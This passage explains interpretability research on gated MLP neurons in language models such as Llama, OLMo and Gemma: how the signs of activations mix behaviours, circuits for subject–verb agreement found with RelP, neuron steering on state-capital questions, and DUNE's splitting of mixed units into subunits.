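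The gate value $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot r$ and the input value $w_{\text{in}} \cdot r$ can each be positive or negative, which gives four combinations. The table below shows them for an invented neuron whose gate value is positive when someone is wearing something and whose input value is positive when the text mentions a garment.

| Text | Gate value | Input value | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wore a coat | 2 | 3 | 5.28 |
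| She wore a smile | 2 | −3 | −5.28 |
| The coat was for sale | −1 | 3 | −0.81 |
| The soup was cold | −1 | −3 | 0.81 |

The activation is positive for both the coat that someone is wearing and the cold soup, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. A list of top positive examples can therefore mix two unrelated behaviors. Another text with a gate value of −1 and an input value of −20 would have an activation of 5.38 and rank above the coat. More often, the weaker behavior would be missing from the list. The list would also leave out "She wore a smile", where the neuron has just as large an effect in the opposite direction.

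Even the sign of a neuron's activation is arbitrary. Reversing the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ leaves the neuron's effect on the model unchanged, since the two minus signs cancel, but it would put "She wore a smile" at the top of the list and the sentence about the coat at the bottom.

### A neuron for "again"

The tool GLUScope shows examples for each sign combination separately. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B, an open model that also uses SwiGLU, on about 20 million tokens of the kind of text it was trained on. For each neuron, they recorded how often each sign combination occurred and its 16 most extreme examples.

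Gerstner and Schütze describe one neuron in the model's last layer in detail. Its output vector points toward "again", while its gate and input vectors both point away from it. They expected the gate and input values to usually have the same sign, since those two vectors are similar, but the gate value was positive and the input value negative in 67.7% of cases. The strongest of these activations, as low as −5.12, usually came just before words like "meanwhile", "instead" or "later".

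When the gate and input values were both positive, the activation reached 3.48, but the researchers saw no pattern in the examples. The clearest pattern appeared when both values were negative, which happened 17.3% of the time. In many of the strongest examples, "again" was a likely next word, for example after "once". The residual stream already pointed toward "again" at those positions, which made both values negative, and the neuron pushed it slightly further in that direction.

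These activations never exceeded 1.58, so an ordinary list of top examples would have left them out. Describing each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as Transluce did for Llama 3.1 8B, wouldn't solve the problem either, because the "again" examples would be grouped with stronger positive activations that have no clear pattern.

This neuron is in the last layer and helps to choose the next word, so it isn't like a clause-level feature. But a neuron in the middle layers could behave the same way. A researcher who tests a Llama neuron on descriptions of clothing should therefore record the gate value, the input value and their product for each sentence.

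### What the weights suggest

Gerstner and Schütze's earlier study, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the three weight vectors of each neuron in 12 models, including several versions of Llama and Gemma. It found that $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$ are nearly perpendicular in most neurons, so a typical neuron responds to two different directions in the residual stream.

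Two perpendicular vectors can still help to detect a single concept, which the study calls double checking. Suppose a concept has the direction (1, 1), $w_{\text{gate}}$ is (1, 0) and $w_{\text{in}}$ is (0, 1), so each vector is partly aligned with the concept. The neuron has a large positive activation only when both coordinates of $r$ are positive, which is true in a quarter of the plane. If both vectors were (1, 0), only the first coordinate would need to be positive, which is true in half of the plane. A gated neuron can therefore be more selective than a neuron with one input vector, which might help it respond to worn clothing without responding to every garment word.

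The study also found that neurons in the early and middle layers tend to write something similar to what they detect. In Llama 3.2 3B, half of the neurons in layers 7 to 11 had an output vector closely aligned with at least one of their two input vectors, or with its opposite, compared with a quarter across the whole model. Most of them strengthened what they detected or added something related to it. In the last few layers, neurons more often weakened what they detected. The pattern is roughly reversed in GPT-2, where the weakening neurons are mostly in earlier layers, so findings from GPT-2 may not carry over to Llama or Gemma.

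A clothing neuron in the middle of Llama might thus add related information for later layers to use. However, the study looked only at weights and examples of activating text, and it didn't ablate any neurons. The individual neurons it describes in the main text are all from the last few layers, and the researchers picked them expecting them to be interpretable.

### Small circuits for subject–verb agreement

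Arora and colleagues did intervene on neurons. They looked for circuits, meaning small parts of a model that account for a particular behavior. Their main task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, using four kinds of sentence from an existing benchmark:

| Kind of sentence | Text and correct verb | Changed text and correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents → are | The parent → is |
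| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

In the third kind, the model has to match the verb to "athlete", which comes before the relative clause, and not to "managers", which is closer to the verb. For each kind, the researchers used 300 sentence pairs to find a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on 40 others.

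They measured the model's behavior by the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the other form. Call this difference $D$. Ablating a unit here means replacing its activation with its average. A good circuit should preserve $D$ when everything outside it is ablated (faithfulness), and $D$ should collapse when the circuit itself is ablated (completeness):

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{D_{\text{circuit kept}} - D_{\text{all ablated}}}{D_{\text{full model}} - D_{\text{all ablated}}} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{D_{\text{circuit ablated}} - D_{\text{all ablated}}}{D_{\text{full model}} - D_{\text{all ablated}}}$$

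Suppose $D$ is 4.5 in the full model and 0.5 with every unit ablated. If keeping only the circuit gives 4.3, faithfulness is 3.8 / 4, or 0.95. If ablating only the circuit gives 0.9, completeness is 0.4 / 4, or 0.1. A perfect circuit would score 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, where lower is better despite the name.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse than SAE latents, partly because researchers measured the MLP layer in the wrong place. They used the coordinates of the layer's output, after the model multiplies each activation by $w_{\text{out}}$ and adds the results. Unlike the activations, those coordinates have no privileged basis. When Arora and colleagues used the activations just after the nonlinearity, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

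Circuits built from neurons still had to be somewhat larger than those built from SAE latents until the researchers changed how they chose which neurons to include. They score each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two sentences in a pair by the sensitivity of $D$ to that activation. The sensitivity changes as the activation changes, so the usual method, integrated gradients, averages it over several steps between the two sentences, which is slow and can be inaccurate.

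The new method, RelP, needs only one backward pass through the model. It treats the attention weights, the normalization and the curved part of Swish as fixed for each sentence, which makes the calculation much simpler. It also corrects for the product inside each gated neuron. If a neuron multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6, crediting each factor with the full product would give a total of 12, so RelP halves each factor's credit to 3.

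With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which is about as small as the circuits made of SAE latents. (A neuron at two token positions counts as two neurons.) The approximations affect only which neurons are chosen, because the researchers tested the circuits in the original model. With the older scoring method, they found a similar advantage for activations over MLP outputs in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where neurons also came close to SAE latents.

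Arora and colleagues then examined a larger circuit of 500 neurons for the sentences with prepositional phrases. At the subject noun, the important neurons were mostly in the middle layers and tracked whether the noun was plural. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, the important neurons were mainly in late layers and tracked the form of the verb.

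The neurons in a small circuit aren't necessarily monosemantic. Another important neuron, in layer 19, has negative activations on plural subjects in English. Its positive activations seem to be on Spanish and Portuguese verbs meaning "can", though the pattern is less clear. The test contains only short English sentences, so the neuron can be useful for English agreement whatever else it responds to.

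### Steering the answer to a question about state capitals

In a second test, Arora and colleagues gave 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" to the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Anthropic had studied this task using learned features and found that its model first identifies the state as Texas and then the capital as Austin.

For the Dallas question, RelP found 257 neurons with a substantial effect. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Scaling each group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fit the group's label.

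The six groups match the ones Anthropic found, but this is less surprising because the researchers knew those categories and chose the 23 neurons by hand. The result for one neuron in layer 23 is stronger. Transluce had described it as responding to "is" in statements about state capitals. The researchers could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of the questions by scaling the neuron's activation to between zero and twice its normal value. These changes in activation were much smaller than the ones Anthropic made to the Golden Gate Bridge latent, so they are better evidence of what the neuron does in normal use.

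Descriptions based on activating text were less helpful for addition problems. Arora and colleagues found neurons that contributed to the answer only when the sum ended in a particular digit, but the descriptions were mostly about numbers, dates or lists. One neuron that mattered for sums ending in 7 was described in terms of years, with examples ending in 7. A neuron labeled "descriptions of music" could also have a role more specific than its label.

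Arora and colleagues' experiments show that Llama uses individual neurons for grammar and facts, but not that it uses any neuron to represent what a clause describes. The agreement task includes relative clauses, but it varies only whether a noun is singular or plural, and it works equally well whether the clause is about managers or coats.

The same method could test descriptive clauses, though. The earlier sentences about a coat that someone wore or inherited form a suitable pair, with $D$ as the logit of "knees" minus the logit of "from". A few hundred such pairs could identify the neurons that affect $D$. Researchers would then have to check whether any of these neurons stay active through descriptions of worn clothing, since some would probably just respond to "wore" or predict "knees".

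### Splitting a mixed unit into subunits

Another approach keeps a polysemantic unit but divides it into parts. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to do this without changing what the model computes. They applied it mainly to vision models, but also to two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B.

In the language models, Bağcı and colleagues split the coordinates of the MLP layer's output. They call these coordinates neurons, but each one is a weighted sum of the layer's MLP neurons, plus a constant in some models. Arora and colleagues found large circuits when they used this same kind of unit.

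DUNE first collects the tokens on which an output coordinate is most active. For each token, it multiplies every MLP neuron's activation by the neuron's weight to get that neuron's contribution. It then groups tokens with similar contributions and creates a subunit for each group. If an MLP neuron contributes mainly to one group, that group's subunit gets all of its weight. Otherwise, the subunits share the weight equally.

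Suppose an output coordinate is active on both music and code, and depends on three MLP neurons with weights of 2, 2 and 1. The first neuron is active only on music, the second only on code and the third on both:

| Text | Activations of the three MLP neurons | Output coordinate | Music subunit, weights (2, 0, 0.5) | Code subunit, weights (0, 2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 4, 0, 2 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
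| Code | 0, 4, 2 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

The two subunits' weights add up to the original weights, so the subunits always add up to the original coordinate and the model behaves exactly as before. Replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, by contrast, changes the model's predictions. But any split of the weights, even a random one, would preserve the model's behavior, so exact reconstruction isn't evidence that the subunits are meaningful. In a vision model, Bağcı and colleagues found that random splitting left units about as incoherent as the originals, while DUNE made them much more coherent.

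The results for language were less impressive. The table compares three kinds of unit in layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M on three tests. The first test was detection. In the second, a language model tried to pick out the one passage among five that didn't belong. The third was simulation. Of the SAEs the researchers trained themselves, the table shows the one that did best on detection.

| Unit | Predicting activity | Finding the odd one out | Predicting strength |
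|---|---|---|---|
| Original output coordinates | 62.1 | 20.3 | 1.5 |
| DUNE subunits | 75.9 | 20.8 | 8.3 |
| SAE latents | 80.7 | 27.8 | 7.0 |

Guessing would find the odd one out 20% of the time, so DUNE's subunits were barely better than chance on that test. One reason is that they are rarely completely inactive, and the standard tests count even weak activity as a response. In the invented example, the music subunit has an activation of 1 on code.

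When the researchers counted only activations above 25% of a subunit's maximum, DUNE scored 85.5 on the first test, the highest of any method at that threshold. At a 75% threshold, it scored 38.3 on the odd-one-out test, below an SAE's 42.6. The subunits therefore seem fairly specific when they are strongly active and much less so otherwise. DUNE's lead in predicting activation strength disappeared in another Gemma layer and in Qwen.

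### Subunits for music releases and sounds of distress

Bağcı and colleagues show three output coordinates from layer 16, each of which responded to very different kinds of text. Language models wrote all the labels in this table, which are shortened here:

| Coordinate | Its own label | Labels of some of its subunits |
|---|---|---|
| 139 | Software development and troubleshooting | Web fonts; the Middle East; discussions of whiteness |
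| 331 | Chemical processes and production | Music releases; cell biology; XML encoding |
| 543 | Mathematical limits and infinity | Sounds of distress; sports scores; copyright notices |

The subunits' patterns are clearly narrower than those of the original coordinates. A high score did not mean that a label was complete. The label for coordinate 543 scored 0.93, even though the passages that activated the coordinate included one about a chicken restaurant and another about the federal no-fly list.

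The music subunit responds to text about artists, bands, albums and songs, especially debut releases and covers. Its example passages are about who released what, including a reissued EP, a debut album and a cover album, and none describes how the music sounds. A topic detector or a detector of words like "album" and "debut" would explain these examples as well as a clause-level feature would.

The subunit for sounds of distress comes closer to detecting a descriptive clause, since its two example passages describe a sound. However, both contain a form of the word "wail", so it may only detect that word. The earlier sentence about gravel turning in a bucket would be a better test, along with descriptions of distress that don't mention any sound.

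The examples also do not show how many such subunits there are. The three coordinates together had 67 subunits, and the researchers' evaluation had sampled only 18. Because DUNE splits each coordinate separately, several coordinates may have subunits for the same thing. The subunits also depend on the text the researchers collected, so a corpus without music reviews would probably not produce a subunit for them.

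DUNE examined different units from Arora and colleagues, so its finding of polysemantic units that need splitting does not contradict their case for using neurons. Each DUNE subunit is a weighted group of MLP neurons, so DUNE's success suggests that output coordinates are poor units and that groups of neurons can be better ones. Arora and colleagues also had to group neurons to make sense of the Dallas circuit, and they say their circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

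Neither study establishes that a single MLP neuron usually has one meaning. Neurons seem adequate for finding which parts of a model affect a particular answer, and using them avoids the errors an SAE introduces. To find out what a model represents about a clause, it would be safer to start with single neurons but also test small groups, because a description of music could activate several neurons that each respond to other things too.
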